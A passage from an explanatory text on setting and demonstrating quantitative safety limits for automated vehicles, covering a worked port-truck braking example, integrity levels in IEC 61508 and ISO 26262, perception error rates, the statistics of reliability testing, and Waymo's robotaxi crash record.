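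In the port, the most exposed worker has 2,000 encounters a year with the truck, about one per working hour. An encounter is an occasion on which the truck has to brake to avoid hitting the worker. If the braking fails, the worker fails to get clear one time in ten, and a worker whom the truck strikes dies one time in five. With a limit of 1 in 100,000 per year, the requirement is

$$f \le \frac{0.00001}{2{,}000 \times 0.1 \times 0.2} = 0.00000025$$

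or 2.5 failures in ten million encounters. At 2,000 encounters a year, that worker would see the braking fail about once in 2,000 years.

The same calculation can start from the average times between events. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) sets a minimum average time between accidents of each severity. It then divides the average time between encounters with pedestrians by that minimum to get the allowed probability of an impact per encounter. For the truck, one encounter an hour and at most one braking failure in four million hours again give an allowed probability of 2.5 in ten million.

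The requirement changes in proportion to each input:

| Change to one input | Highest allowed failure probability per encounter |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5 in ten million |
| 20,000 encounters a year instead of 2,000 | 2.5 in 100 million |
| 200 encounters a year, because the port fences off a walkway | 2.5 in a million |
| The worker never gets clear, because the truck is silent | 2.5 in 100 million |
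| One struck worker in 50 dies instead of one in five, because the truck is slower | 2.5 in a million |

A fence or a lower speed may therefore reduce risk as much as a detector that fails a tenth as often, and probably costs less. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about cars. It uses simplified figures to describe the method behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h.

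In one of their examples, the car ahead steers around a vehicle that has stopped partly in the lane. This happens once in 50 hours of driving, a system that does not react always crashes, and one crash in ten is fatal. If the makers allow this scenario one death per billion hours, the system may fail to react at most 5 times in ten million occurrences. In another example, a tree falls between the car and the vehicle ahead. This happens only about 6 times in a billion hours, so the makers can accept the risk even if the car does nothing. When the required failure rate seems unachievable for the sensors, as in their example of automatic lane changes, they advise removing the function from the product.

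### Where the multiplication can mislead

The formula's result is only as accurate as its inputs, which depend partly on the system itself. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, criticise a similar formula in an annex to ISO 21448. That standard covers hazards from vehicle functions that work as specified but not well enough for the situation. Makers following it choose a benchmark, derive a tolerable rate for each harm and then decide what evidence would show that they meet that rate (*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, 2025).

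The annex treats the chances of exposure, escape and severe injury as known from field data. Putze and colleagues object that a car that drives itself only when following another vehicle will meet more trucks shedding ice than other cars do. In the port, route-planning software that sends trucks past the canteen increases encounters between trucks and workers. Workers who come to trust the truck may stop listening for it, so fewer of them get clear when it fails.

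The annex also doesn't add up the risks from different causes of the same harm. On a sheet of ice, the people in a car can be injured because it followed too closely or swerved badly, and both risks count towards the same limit. Putze and colleagues add up the risks from every known combination of trigger, behaviour and event. Where combinations overlap, the sum overstates the risk, which is an error on the safe side.

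Multiplying averages can also underestimate the risk. Suppose nine encounters in ten happen by day, when the braking fails once in ten million encounters and workers fail to get clear 5 per cent of the time. The rest happen at night, when the braking fails 16 times in ten million and workers fail to get clear 55 per cent of the time. The averages are still 2.5 in ten million for the braking and 10 per cent for the workers. But most braking failures now happen at night, when workers are less likely to get clear, so the worker's risk of death is 3.7 in 100,000 per year, almost four times the limit. Werling and colleagues recommend using cautious estimates in such cases, or splitting the scenario, here into day and night.

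Some functions run continuously, so there are no separate occasions to count. For example, a truck driving beside a footpath has to steer correctly the whole time. In this case, engineers replace $n_s f_s$ with the number of hours a year the truck spends beside the worker, multiplied by the hourly rate of steering failures.

### Sharing the limit

The figure of 2.5 in ten million allocates the whole risk limit to the braking scenario. If steering errors and falling containers account for a fifth of that limit, the braking has to meet 2 in ten million. The port's inputs are uncertain by much more than this difference, so 2.5 in ten million is still a reasonable target, provided everyone treats it as the maximum for braking.

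*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) calls the total tolerable risk a "risk budget", which developers divide among the patterns of error that can cause a crash. Equal shares are simple, but some scenarios are much harder to handle than others. Werling and colleagues set provisional shares at the start of a project, then move them between scenarios once they have measured how the system performs, provided the total stays within the limit. Reducing one risk can also increase another. A truck that brakes at the slightest sign of a person will fail to detect fewer people but make more needless emergency stops, which can shift its load or cause a vehicle behind to run into it.

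Engineers then divide each scenario's share among the components. If a fault in the detector, the planning software or the brakes is enough to prevent the truck from braking, their failure probabilities must add up to no more than 2.5 in ten million. Redundant components can each have a higher failure probability, as long as they seldom fail together.

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, applies such a division to a learned component in a camera system that warns pilots when they are taxiing toward a no-entry sign. Loss of the warning counts as a minor failure, which aviation rules allow once in 1,000 flight hours. Based on an analysis of the system's parts, the allowed probability of missing a sign is 4 in 10,000 per flight. A flight meets two signs on average, so Pai halves this to 2 in 10,000 per sign.

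That is 800 times looser than the truck's requirement. The pilots also watch for the signs, and the camera only helps them if they are distracted. In the port, the worker's alertness is the only protection left when the truck fails, and the calculation already includes it.

### Integrity levels

Many engineers never see a requirement as exact as 2.5 in ten million, because the standards group requirements into levels. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety functions that rely on electronics and software, has four safety integrity levels (SILs):

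| Level | Failure probability per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
| SIL 2 | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| SIL 3 | $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| SIL 4 | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |

The probabilities per demand apply to functions needed no more than about once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, and the hourly rates apply to functions used more often or continuously. The truck has to brake for the worker about once an hour, so the hourly rate applies. At 2.5 failures per ten million encounters, one encounter an hour gives $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$ failures per hour, which is SIL 2. Someone who mistakenly used the probabilities per demand would conclude that the truck needed something far stricter than SIL 4.

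Carmakers use ISO 26262, which rates each hazard by grading three factors, without calculating a probability. As *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains, assessors grade how badly the hazard could hurt someone (severity, S0 to S3), how often the situation arises (exposure, E0 to E4) and how well the people involved could avoid the harm (controllability, C0 to C3, where C3 is the worst). If none of the grades is zero, their sum determines the Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL. A sum of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D, the strictest. Lower sums require only ordinary quality management.

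If the port applied this scheme to its truck, the severity would be S3 and the exposure E4. Class C2 is for hazards that 90 to 99 per cent of people can avoid. Workers get clear of the truck 90 per cent of the time, so the hazard just falls within that class. The three class numbers add up to 9, which gives ASIL C. If workers got clear 89 per cent of the time, the class would be C3 and the rating ASIL D, although the calculated risk would rise by only a tenth.

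Broad classes can also obscure how demanding a requirement is. Werling and colleagues' example of the partly blocked lane allows only 5 failures in ten million, yet its grades of S3, E2 and C3 give ASIL B, the second-lowest rating. *Risk Management Core* (2023) criticises ISO 26262 for handling risk only implicitly. Matching sums of grades to ratings requires some idea of tolerable risk, but the standard does not state one.

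Werling and colleagues use ISO 26262's hardware limits to estimate the order of magnitude of its implicit limit for ASIL D. Their estimate is about one failure in 100 million hours, close to what the German mortality rule would allow for a car used 400 hours a year. Because the standard applies this limit to each hazard separately, the total risk grows with the number of hazards, a weakness it shares with aviation's limit for each failure condition. Werling and colleagues would prefer manufacturers to state their own limit and derive the integrity levels from it, as IEC 61508 permits.

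### Why the levels prescribe rigour

An integrity level mostly specifies how software developers must work. For ASIL B, for example, they have to run automated checks on the source code and show that their tests exercise every line and branch. They don't have to show that the program's failure rate is below a given limit. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, points out that the numbers in IEC 61508 apply to safety functions and their random failures, and that the standard sets no explicit figures for software. Pai describes the same practice in aviation, where failure probabilities are deliberately left out of the software guidelines.

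Electronic parts fail at random, and a manufacturer can count the failures among thousands of identical ones. A programming mistake is present in every copy and causes a failure whenever an input triggers it. Standards call such failures systematic. Programmers can remove a mistake once they find it, so it makes more sense to require a careful search for mistakes than to estimate how often they will cause failures. Werling and colleagues add that engineers have no broadly accepted way to measure software reliability statistically, and rely on methods that have worked in past projects.

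The approach depends on developers being able to correct each error they find, which they usually can't do with a learned component. Suppose a car must detect every pedestrian within 50 metres and locate each one to within one metre. Werling and colleagues say that no current perception system always meets this requirement, and that thorough testing will always find violations. More training can make violations rarer, but there is no faulty line of code for the developers to correct.

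*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) finds that the usual software methods still help with the programs that train and run a model. They can catch a division by zero, but are poorly suited to errors caused by cases missing from the training data. Newer guidance has not solved this problem. According to Werling and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles, recommends the same development methods for every integrity level. A stricter rating therefore adds little to the recommendations for the machine-learning component, which most needs attention. ISO 21448 addresses weak performance, but Putze and colleagues note that it lets manufacturers assess every risk qualitatively.

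Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, conclude that the present software standards do not apply to learned components, because learned models are random by nature and the standards consider only systematic errors in software. The conclusion is sound but the reason is too simple, since a frozen component is not itself random. As Pai explains, it has a failure probability because the images arrive at random:

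$$f = \sum_x p(x)\, e(x)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability, taken from the operational profile, that input $x$ occurs in use, and $e(x)$ is 1 if the component gets $x$ wrong and 0 otherwise.

The formula also applies to an ordinary program with a bug, and Ladkin declines to endorse the standards' distinction between random and systematic failures. In practice, a learned component differs because it keeps many errors that nobody can list or remove, so its makers need to know how often those errors will matter. Pai expects aviation regulators to require numerical targets for learned components in addition to the usual development rigour. Such targets have a weakness because, as Burton warns, nobody ever knows a complex system's operational profile completely.

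### Errors per image and failures per encounter

Developers often report a detector's accuracy, which is the share of images it gets right. If one image in 1,000 contains a person, a detector that never reports anybody is 99.9 per cent accurate and would never make the truck brake. The miss rate, which is the share of images containing people in which the detector fails to report them, is more useful. But the truck's requirement applies to encounters, and each encounter produces a series of images.

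Suppose the detector misses the person in 1 per cent of the images that show one, and takes four images before it is too late to brake. Depending on how the truck uses the images and how the misses cluster, the same miss rate can produce very different results:

| Assumption | Failures per encounter | Compared with 2.5 in ten million |
|---|---|---|
| Misses are independent, and one detection makes the truck brake | 1 in 100 million | 25 times better |
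| Misses are independent, and the truck needs two detections | 4 in a million | 16 times worse |
| One detection is enough, but the detector misses one person in 10,000 in every image | 1 in 10,000 | 400 times worse |

In the first case, the detector must miss four times in a row, which has a probability of $0.01^4$. Makers may require two detections before the truck brakes so that it does not brake for shadows, but then three misses out of four cause a failure. The last case could arise from an unusual coat that the detector never recognises. The coat adds only about a hundredth of a percentage point to the miss rate, too little to notice in a test report.

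Real detectors often behave like the one that never recognises the coat. According to *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019), standard tracking software assumes that detections are independent from one moment to the next, which is unrealistic when a complex detector produces frequent updates. Salay and colleagues think the assumption can hold for errors caused by rain, since the drops change from image to image, but not for errors caused by a reflective surface on an oncoming car, since the surface is still there in the next image. The calculation that links images to encounters may therefore need to differ between conditions, even for the same detector.

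A high miss rate can also be harmless if the misses are scattered. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated one car following another and found that raising the detection rate prevented more collisions only up to a rate of about 75 per cent. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a crash if the gaps between detections were short enough. A useful requirement therefore limits both the average miss rate and, as Burton recommends, the number of times in a row the detector may miss the same person.

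Errors also differ in their consequences. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a street scene with nine objects. The detector found five and made no false detections, so its precision, the share of its detections that were correct, was 100 per cent. The proposed safety score was zero, however, because one of the four missed objects was a cyclist whom the car could have hit. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) makes a less drastic change by calculating a separate miss rate for each category of error.

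In *MTBF Model for AVs*, Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) count only errors that would change what the vehicle does, such as missing a stationary car in its lane. They multiply the rate of these errors by the probability of a situation where such an error causes a collision. Using recordings from German motorways, they calculate that the error rate must be below $10^{-5}$ to average one million hours between collisions. They treat errors and dangerous situations as independent, although darkness or fog can make both more likely.

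Salay and colleagues avoid part of this problem by testing the detector on images from the dangerous scenario, separately for conditions such as rain, and counting only the errors that matter in that scenario. For the truck, the test images would show people on its route and within braking distance, so missing a worker behind a fence 200 metres away would not count.

### Scenarios nobody has listed

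A sum over scenarios covers only the listed scenarios. The bound that Putze and colleagues propose explicitly assumes that harm arises only in those scenarios, and Werling and colleagues know of no method that is guaranteed to find every hazard.

Makers can shorten the list and miss fewer scenarios if they define each one by its consequences. Werling and colleagues leave rain out at this stage because it makes a braking failure more likely but does not change what happens in the collision. The scenario "a worker is on the route and the truck does not brake" then includes failures due to rain, low sun or an unfamiliar jacket, even if nobody has thought of the jacket. Overlooking the jacket can still make the estimated failure probability too low, but the limit already covers deaths from failures it causes. A worker asleep under a parked truck is a different scenario, and no part of the limit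 covers it if it is not on the list.

Salay and colleagues reserve a share of the budget for whatever the list omits. To illustrate its size, they use an American catalogue of situations that lead to crashes, which covers 99.4 per cent of reported crashes involving light vehicles and leaves 0.6 per cent. They acknowledge that this assumes crashes between human drivers are a guide to crashes caused by machines. That assumption is doubtful for learned components, because a detector can fail to detect a person whom a human driver would notice.

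IEC's *Probabilistic risk analysis of technological systems* (2016) is more cautious about what calculation can do. It restricts its methods to known events that occur at random, and it counts software bugs as unknown events.

Even a generous reserve tightens the braking requirement surprisingly little. Setting aside a tenth of the port's limit would tighten it from 2.5 to 2.25 in ten million, and setting aside half would tighten it to 1.25. The port has no good way to choose between them, because it cannot test scenarios that nobody has imagined. A reserve also does not keep the unlisted risk within its share. A lower speed limit helps with that, because a slower truck gives people more time to get clear and hits them less hard, whether or not anyone foresaw how they would end up in its way.

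## Showing by testing and operation that failures are rare enough

The yard truck must not fail to brake in more than 2.5 of every ten million encounters with a person. The most direct way to check this is to operate trucks and count the failures. Simple probability gives the number of encounters needed, and for the strictest requirements in engineering, such a test would take centuries.

### How many trials without a failure

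Suppose the truck fails with probability $p$ in each encounter, independently of all the others. The chance that it gets through $n$ encounters without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Testers commonly want no more than a 5 per cent chance of passing a truck that misses the requirement, so they set this expression equal to 0.05 and solve for $n$:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{p} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

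Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the truck, it requires 12 million encounters without a brake failure. If all the port's trucks and workers together produce 10,000 encounters a day, the test takes 1,200 days.

The result is stated with "95 per cent confidence", which means that a truck that did not meet the requirement would have had a 95 per cent or greater chance of failing at least once during the test. People often misread this as a 95 per cent chance that the truck meets the requirement. Someone who had good reason to think that most new trucks do not meet the requirement should still have doubts after the same test.

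If the truck does fail, the testers can carry on, but they need more encounters to support the same claim:

| Failures during the test | Encounters needed | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 million | 1,200 |
| 1 | 19 million | 1,900 |
| 2 | 25 million | 2,500 |
| 3 | 31 million | 3,100 |

A truck that meets the requirement can also fail the test. If its true failure probability is half the limit, it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 12 million encounters without a failure. If the probability is a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74 per cent. A maker who wants a good chance of passing first time therefore needs a truck whose failure probability is far below the limit.

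The workers bear some risk during the test. A truck exactly at the limit fails three times on average in 12 million encounters, and one braking failure in 50 kills somebody, so the expected number of deaths is 0.06. A truck a hundred times worse would fail about once every four days, so the testers would soon notice. The testers can protect the workers by putting a person on board with a brake pedal, but then they have to judge whether the truck would have stopped by itself each time that person brakes.

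### What the rule assumes

The rule of three assumes that encounters are independent. Suppose a worker passes the same truck 50 times in a shift, wearing the same jacket in the same light, and the detector either recognises that worker every time or never does. Those 50 encounters count as only one trial. If all 12 million of the port's encounters are repeated this way, they amount to 240,000 trials, which support a limit of only one failure in 80,000, fifty times weaker than the requirement.

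Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that a cautious assessor who doubts that tests are independent, and who starts with too little confidence in a system, may eventually lose confidence as the system keeps succeeding. An unreliable system can run for a very long time without failing if easy conditions persist, so the assessor begins to attribute a long enough run to easy conditions more than to reliability. At the port, a year of dry weather could produce such a run.

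The system also has to stay the same while evidence is collected. If the developers update the truck's software every month, each version has at most about 300,000 encounters. That is enough to support a limit of one failure in 100,000 encounters, which is 40 times weaker than the requirement. The later section on systems that change considers whether evidence from one version can count towards the next. A self-learning truck may never have a fixed version to test.

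The test encounters must occur in the same proportions as in real use. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) wrote that they knew of no way to use tests in one environment to predict a program's reliability in another. In the earlier example, the truck's braking fails once in ten million encounters by day and 16 times in ten million at night, and a tenth of all encounters happen at night. The average failure rate is exactly at the limit, so a representative test would pass the truck 5 per cent of the time, but a test held only by day would pass it 30 per cent of the time.

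Finally, the port has to notice failures even when nobody is hit. Workers get clear of the truck nine times out of ten when it fails to brake, so a port that records only collisions would detect a tenth of the failures. It would need 120 million encounters, or about 33 years, to reach the same conclusion. Recording every late or missing brake application would require a tenth as many encounters.

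### Why testing cannot reach the strictest requirements

Aircraft computers have to meet far lower limits than the truck. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out at NASA how long it would take to test a system that may fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for about ten billion hours between failures. The expected wait for a single failure depends on how many copies run at once:

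| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Even these times are too short, because one failure gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate. Butler and Finelli add that such systems cost so much that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

Developers normally repair a program when it fails, but Butler and Finelli found that extrapolating from its improvement would still require impractically long tests. They used data on six programs from an earlier experiment. One program's failure probability per input fell from 98 per cent to 0.08 per cent over the removal of its first six bugs. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these probabilities, and the line reached the required level after 23 bugs. Testers would need about 340,000 years to find the last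 of those bugs because it would appear so rarely. For the other programs, they would need between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Running tests faster than real time, which the next section covers, shortens the wait but does not remove the problem for complex real-time systems.

Debugging improves reliability less as testing continues. Littlewood and Strigini followed the debugging of a command and control system and estimated its average time to the next failure after each repair. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Developers find and remove the bugs that cause frequent failures early. Each remaining bug rarely causes a failure, so it takes longer to find and removing it helps less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000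 years of running.

A repair can also introduce a new fault, and nobody can know in advance how serious it will be. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted several such growth models to 51 months of data from Waymo, the American robotaxi company. The data covered 528 disengagements, when control passed from the software to a human driver. After correcting the models for their past errors, they could predict reasonably well how far the cars would drive before the next disengagement. They still advise against using the models to decide whether a system is safe, because a bad software change does not show up in the data until it causes a failure. Retraining a learned component is also a software change, and often a large one.

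Another idea is to have three teams write separate versions of a program and have the versions vote on each output. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions will hardly ever fail together. Butler and Finelli object that testing cannot confirm that the failures are independent. Two versions might fail together once in ten million hours, a thousand times more often than if their failures were independent, and a century of testing would probably not reveal it. In an experiment they describe, 27 separately written versions of one program processed a million inputs each and failed together far more often than independent programs would.

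A failure-free run supports only modest predictions. Littlewood and Strigini show that if an observer starts with no relevant knowledge and a system has run for $t_0$ hours without failure, the probability that it will run for another $t$ hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

When $t = t_0$, this probability is one half, so the system has only even odds of running without failure for as long again as it already has. For even odds of a billion more failure-free hours, the observer must first see a billion failure-free hours of testing.

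None of this depends on the technology of 1993, so it applies equally to neural networks. The yard truck's requirement is easier to test than an airliner's because it is about 2.5 failures in ten million hours of a worker's exposure, just within the range that Butler and Finelli call moderate. With enough trucks, the port can test whether they meet it in a matter of years.

### The mileage needed for road vehicles

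In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, of the American research organisation RAND, applied the rule of three to road deaths. Human drivers in the United States were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that they do no worse, as RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) also explains.

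Showing that the cars are better takes much longer. If their true death rate were 20 per cent below the human rate, testers would need about 5 billion miles of driving to demonstrate an improvement, and about 43 people would die during those miles. The distance is so long because testers have to distinguish 43 deaths from the 54 that human drivers would have caused, and chance can produce a difference that large. Testers would need far fewer miles to show that a car was better if it were ten times safer than human drivers.

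Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, was disappointed that the RAND paper mentions neither Butler and Finelli nor Littlewood and Strigini, who had found the same obstacle in aviation more than twenty years earlier. The calculation also assumes that cars and roads stay the same over hundreds of millions of miles, which they don't. Another contributor to the discussion defends the calculation because its assumptions are ideal. If a company's mileage is too small to support its claim even under those assumptions, the claim is certainly too strong, and companies still make such claims.

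### Giving credit for what engineers already know

Before a truck enters a port, its makers have run simulations, checked the emergency brake and perhaps watched similar trucks elsewhere. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with test results, but in the usual method assessors must give a probability for every possible value of the failure rate before the test begins. When a test produces few failures or none, the result depends heavily on the shape of that distribution, and assessors seldom have evidence for the shape.

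Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, need only two statements from the assessor:

- a confidence $\theta$ that the failure probability is no higher than an engineering goal $\varepsilon$, which is stricter than the claim $p$ that the test is meant to support
- a floor below which the failure probability cannot lie, since tyres and other hardware sometimes fail however good the software is

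Infinitely many distributions fit these statements. The method searches them for the one that leaves the least confidence in the claim after the test, and reports that confidence. When the test produces no failures, the worst distribution has only two points. It puts the probability $\theta$ exactly at the goal and the remaining $1-\theta$ just above the claim, where an unacceptable system is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. The confidence $c$ after $n$ successes is then at least

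$$c = \frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

and solving for $n$ gives

$$n \approx \frac{1}{p-\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{c\,(1-\theta)}{(1-c)\,\theta}$$

Zhao and colleagues apply this to the RAND problem, with a goal a hundred times stricter than the human death rate. The table adds the case of 50 per cent prior confidence and the same calculations for the yard truck:

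| Prior confidence in the goal | Miles without a death | Truck encounters without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of three, no prior | 275 million | 12 million (1,200 days) |
| 10 per cent | 476 million | 21 million (2,100 days) |
| 50 per cent | 273 million | 12 million (1,200 days) |
| 90 per cent | 69 million | 3 million (300 days) |

With such a strict goal, prior knowledge shortens the test only if the assessor is more than about 50 per cent confident that the system meets it. If the goal is more than three-quarters of the claim, even an assessor with 90 per cent prior confidence needs a longer test than the rule of three requires. No amount of failure-free driving will support a claim stricter than the goal, because the assessor never stated any belief about lower values.

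The saving looks less impressive because the test only raises the assessor's confidence from 90 to 95 per cent, so most of that confidence must come from other evidence. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for the case where the initial belief rests on a development method's record. After $n$ successes in $n$ projects, an observer with no other knowledge should expect the next to succeed with probability $(n+1)/(n+2)$, so reaching 90 per cent takes eight successes. In the truck's case, each success would be a similar truck with a failure probability a hundred times lower than required, and showing that for just one of them would take 1.2 billion failure-free encounters.

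Zhao and colleagues acknowledged in their 2019 paper that nobody had solved the problem of justifying strong enough prior beliefs for autonomous vehicles. They put most hope in simple safety subsystems without machine learning, such as one that stops the vehicle, because engineers can verify these by conventional methods. That seems right, so the method is most useful for systems whose safety does not depend mainly on the learned component.

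A single failure also greatly increases the number of encounters this method requires. Suppose the port starts with 90 per cent confidence that the truck meets its goal, and the truck then fails once. With the floor that Zhao and colleagues use, one failure in a million billion trials, the number of encounters needed rises from 3 million to about 80 million, which would take 22 years. The rule of three, adjusted for one failure, requires 19 million. The conservative method requires more because, in its worst distribution, a truck that meets the goal would now almost never fail, so the failure is strong evidence that the truck does not meet it.

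The same approach can be used when a system moves to new surroundings. In one example, a car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, and an assessor is 99 per cent sure that a second city is no more dangerous for it. The car needs about 19 million more miles in the second city to support the same claim there. If the assessor is only 80 per cent sure, the car needs 170 million, more than twice the original test.

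### Records that leave out the kind of failure

A detector can fail by missing a worker or by reporting one who isn't there, but many operating records show only that it failed. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied how much this missing detail matters for a function that decides whether a vehicle may carry on or has to intervene. They extended conservative Bayesian inference to two kinds of failure and compared assessors who know which kind occurred with assessors who know only the total number of failures.

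If there are no failures, the two assessors need the same number of successes. After one failure, the numbers they need can differ greatly. In an example with about 900 billion earlier successes, the assessor with the detailed record needs about 10 trillion more to recover 95 per cent confidence, while the assessor with the coarse record needs about a thousandth as many. Under weaker prior knowledge, the gap is infinite because the assessor with the detailed record can never recover any confidence.

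The infinite result comes from the worst-case reasoning. If the assessor has no evidence that a good detector sometimes misses people, the worst-case distribution may give a good detector zero probability of missing anyone. A single recorded miss then proves that the detector is not a good one. With a coarse record, the detector could still be good, because the failure could have been a false alarm. Few engineers would believe that a good detector never misses anyone, and Salako and Muhammad avoid the infinite result by requiring a small minimum probability for each kind of failure. But the thousandfold gap remains even then, so coarse records can make a claim too optimistic even with a method designed to be cautious.

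When the kinds of failure are unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination and using the lowest result. Recording the kind of each failure is better, but takes some effort. If the truck brakes and nobody gets hurt, the log does not show whether the braking was necessary. Somebody has to reconstruct what would have happened if it had not braked, usually in a simulation, and the answer depends on the simulation. Salako and Muhammad assume that these judgements are correct. Their numerical targets are illustrative, and they have not linked them to accident rates.

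### The record of Waymo's robotaxis

The most real-world evidence on a driverless system comes from Waymo. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. On its safety pages, Waymo compares the number of crashes its cars have had with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It gives most results as percentages and differences, and the counts below are calculated from these. The intervals cover chance variation in Waymo's own crashes and treat the human figures as exact.

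| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95 per cent | 85 to 99 per cent |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82 per cent | 79 to 85 per cent |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82 per cent | 77 to 85 per cent |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93 per cent | 84 to 97 per cent |

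Chance cannot explain the difference between three serious crashes and the 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. Because three is a small number, the true average distance between serious crashes could be anywhere from about 31 million to 440 million miles, but even the low end is well above the 4.7 million miles for human drivers.

The improvement varies by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 404. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes where human drivers would have had 169, a reduction of only 48 per cent. Rear-end crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's total. The counts do not separate crashes in which the Waymo car hit another vehicle from those in which another driver hit the Waymo car.

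#### What the record says about deaths

Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. At most three of the crashes in the combined category were fatal. If none were, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. One fatal crash would raise the limit to 1.7, and three to 2.9.

RAND used the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to calculate that, in the best possible case, 275 million miles are needed to show that automated cars kill no more people than human drivers do. Waymo's 271.3 million miles are just short of that. The comparison is rough, since the national figure counts deaths instead of fatal crashes and includes fast rural roads. The large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, but this inference would be wrong if the software's rare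 failures were unusually lethal.

#### Whether the comparison is fair

The comparison is with all human drivers in the area, an easier standard to meet than the "competent and careful" driver that many regulators require. Waymo says it would also like to compare itself with unimpaired drivers, but nobody knows how many miles they drive. As a rough check, if careful drivers had half the average crash rate, they would have had 29 serious crashes and 512 injury crashes over the same distance, still clearly more than Waymo's 3 and 183.

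Other choices matter less than one might expect. Many people never report minor crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury figure on the assumption that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries, which if anything favours the human drivers. Newer cars are safer than old ones, but a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles found that Waymo's advantage was almost as large against recent models. Waymo also adjusts for the districts where its cars drive, which matters because San Francisco's human injury rate is more than three times that of Phoenix, but it cannot yet adjust for the time of day.

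According to Waymo, its cars had fewer injury crashes than human drivers in every city, but the reduction varied: 65 per cent in Los Angeles, 71 per cent in Phoenix, 84 per cent in Austin, 87 per cent in Atlanta and 90 per cent in San Francisco. Most of the variation comes from the human drivers, whose rate ranges from 1.95 to 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while that of Waymo's cars ranges from 0.52 to 0.86. The overall percentage is therefore a poor guide to any single city, especially one where people already drive fairly safely.

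The record also has two limits that no adjustment can remove. It covers only ordinary streets, because Waymo had driven too few freeway miles to compare. And it pools every version of the software since the service began, to gain statistical power. Most of the miles are recent, but the total describes a series of different systems. Waymo says the figures are not meant to establish whether a new release is safe enough, which it decides by other means before each release.

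The rarer a type of crash is among human drivers, the more miles a single software version must drive without a crash that serious to show that it is no worse than they are. For serious-injury crashes, it would need about 14 million miles. Waymo drives millions of miles a week, so it could gather that evidence within weeks if it did not change the software. For fatal crashes, the version would need 275 million miles, and Waymo would almost certainly have replaced it by then.

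### Unsafe behaviour behind a good average

Waymo began offering freeway rides in California and Phoenix in November 2025. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that a Waymo executive acknowledged at the time that collisions are more severe on freeways and that construction work and police activity can look different there. On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety".

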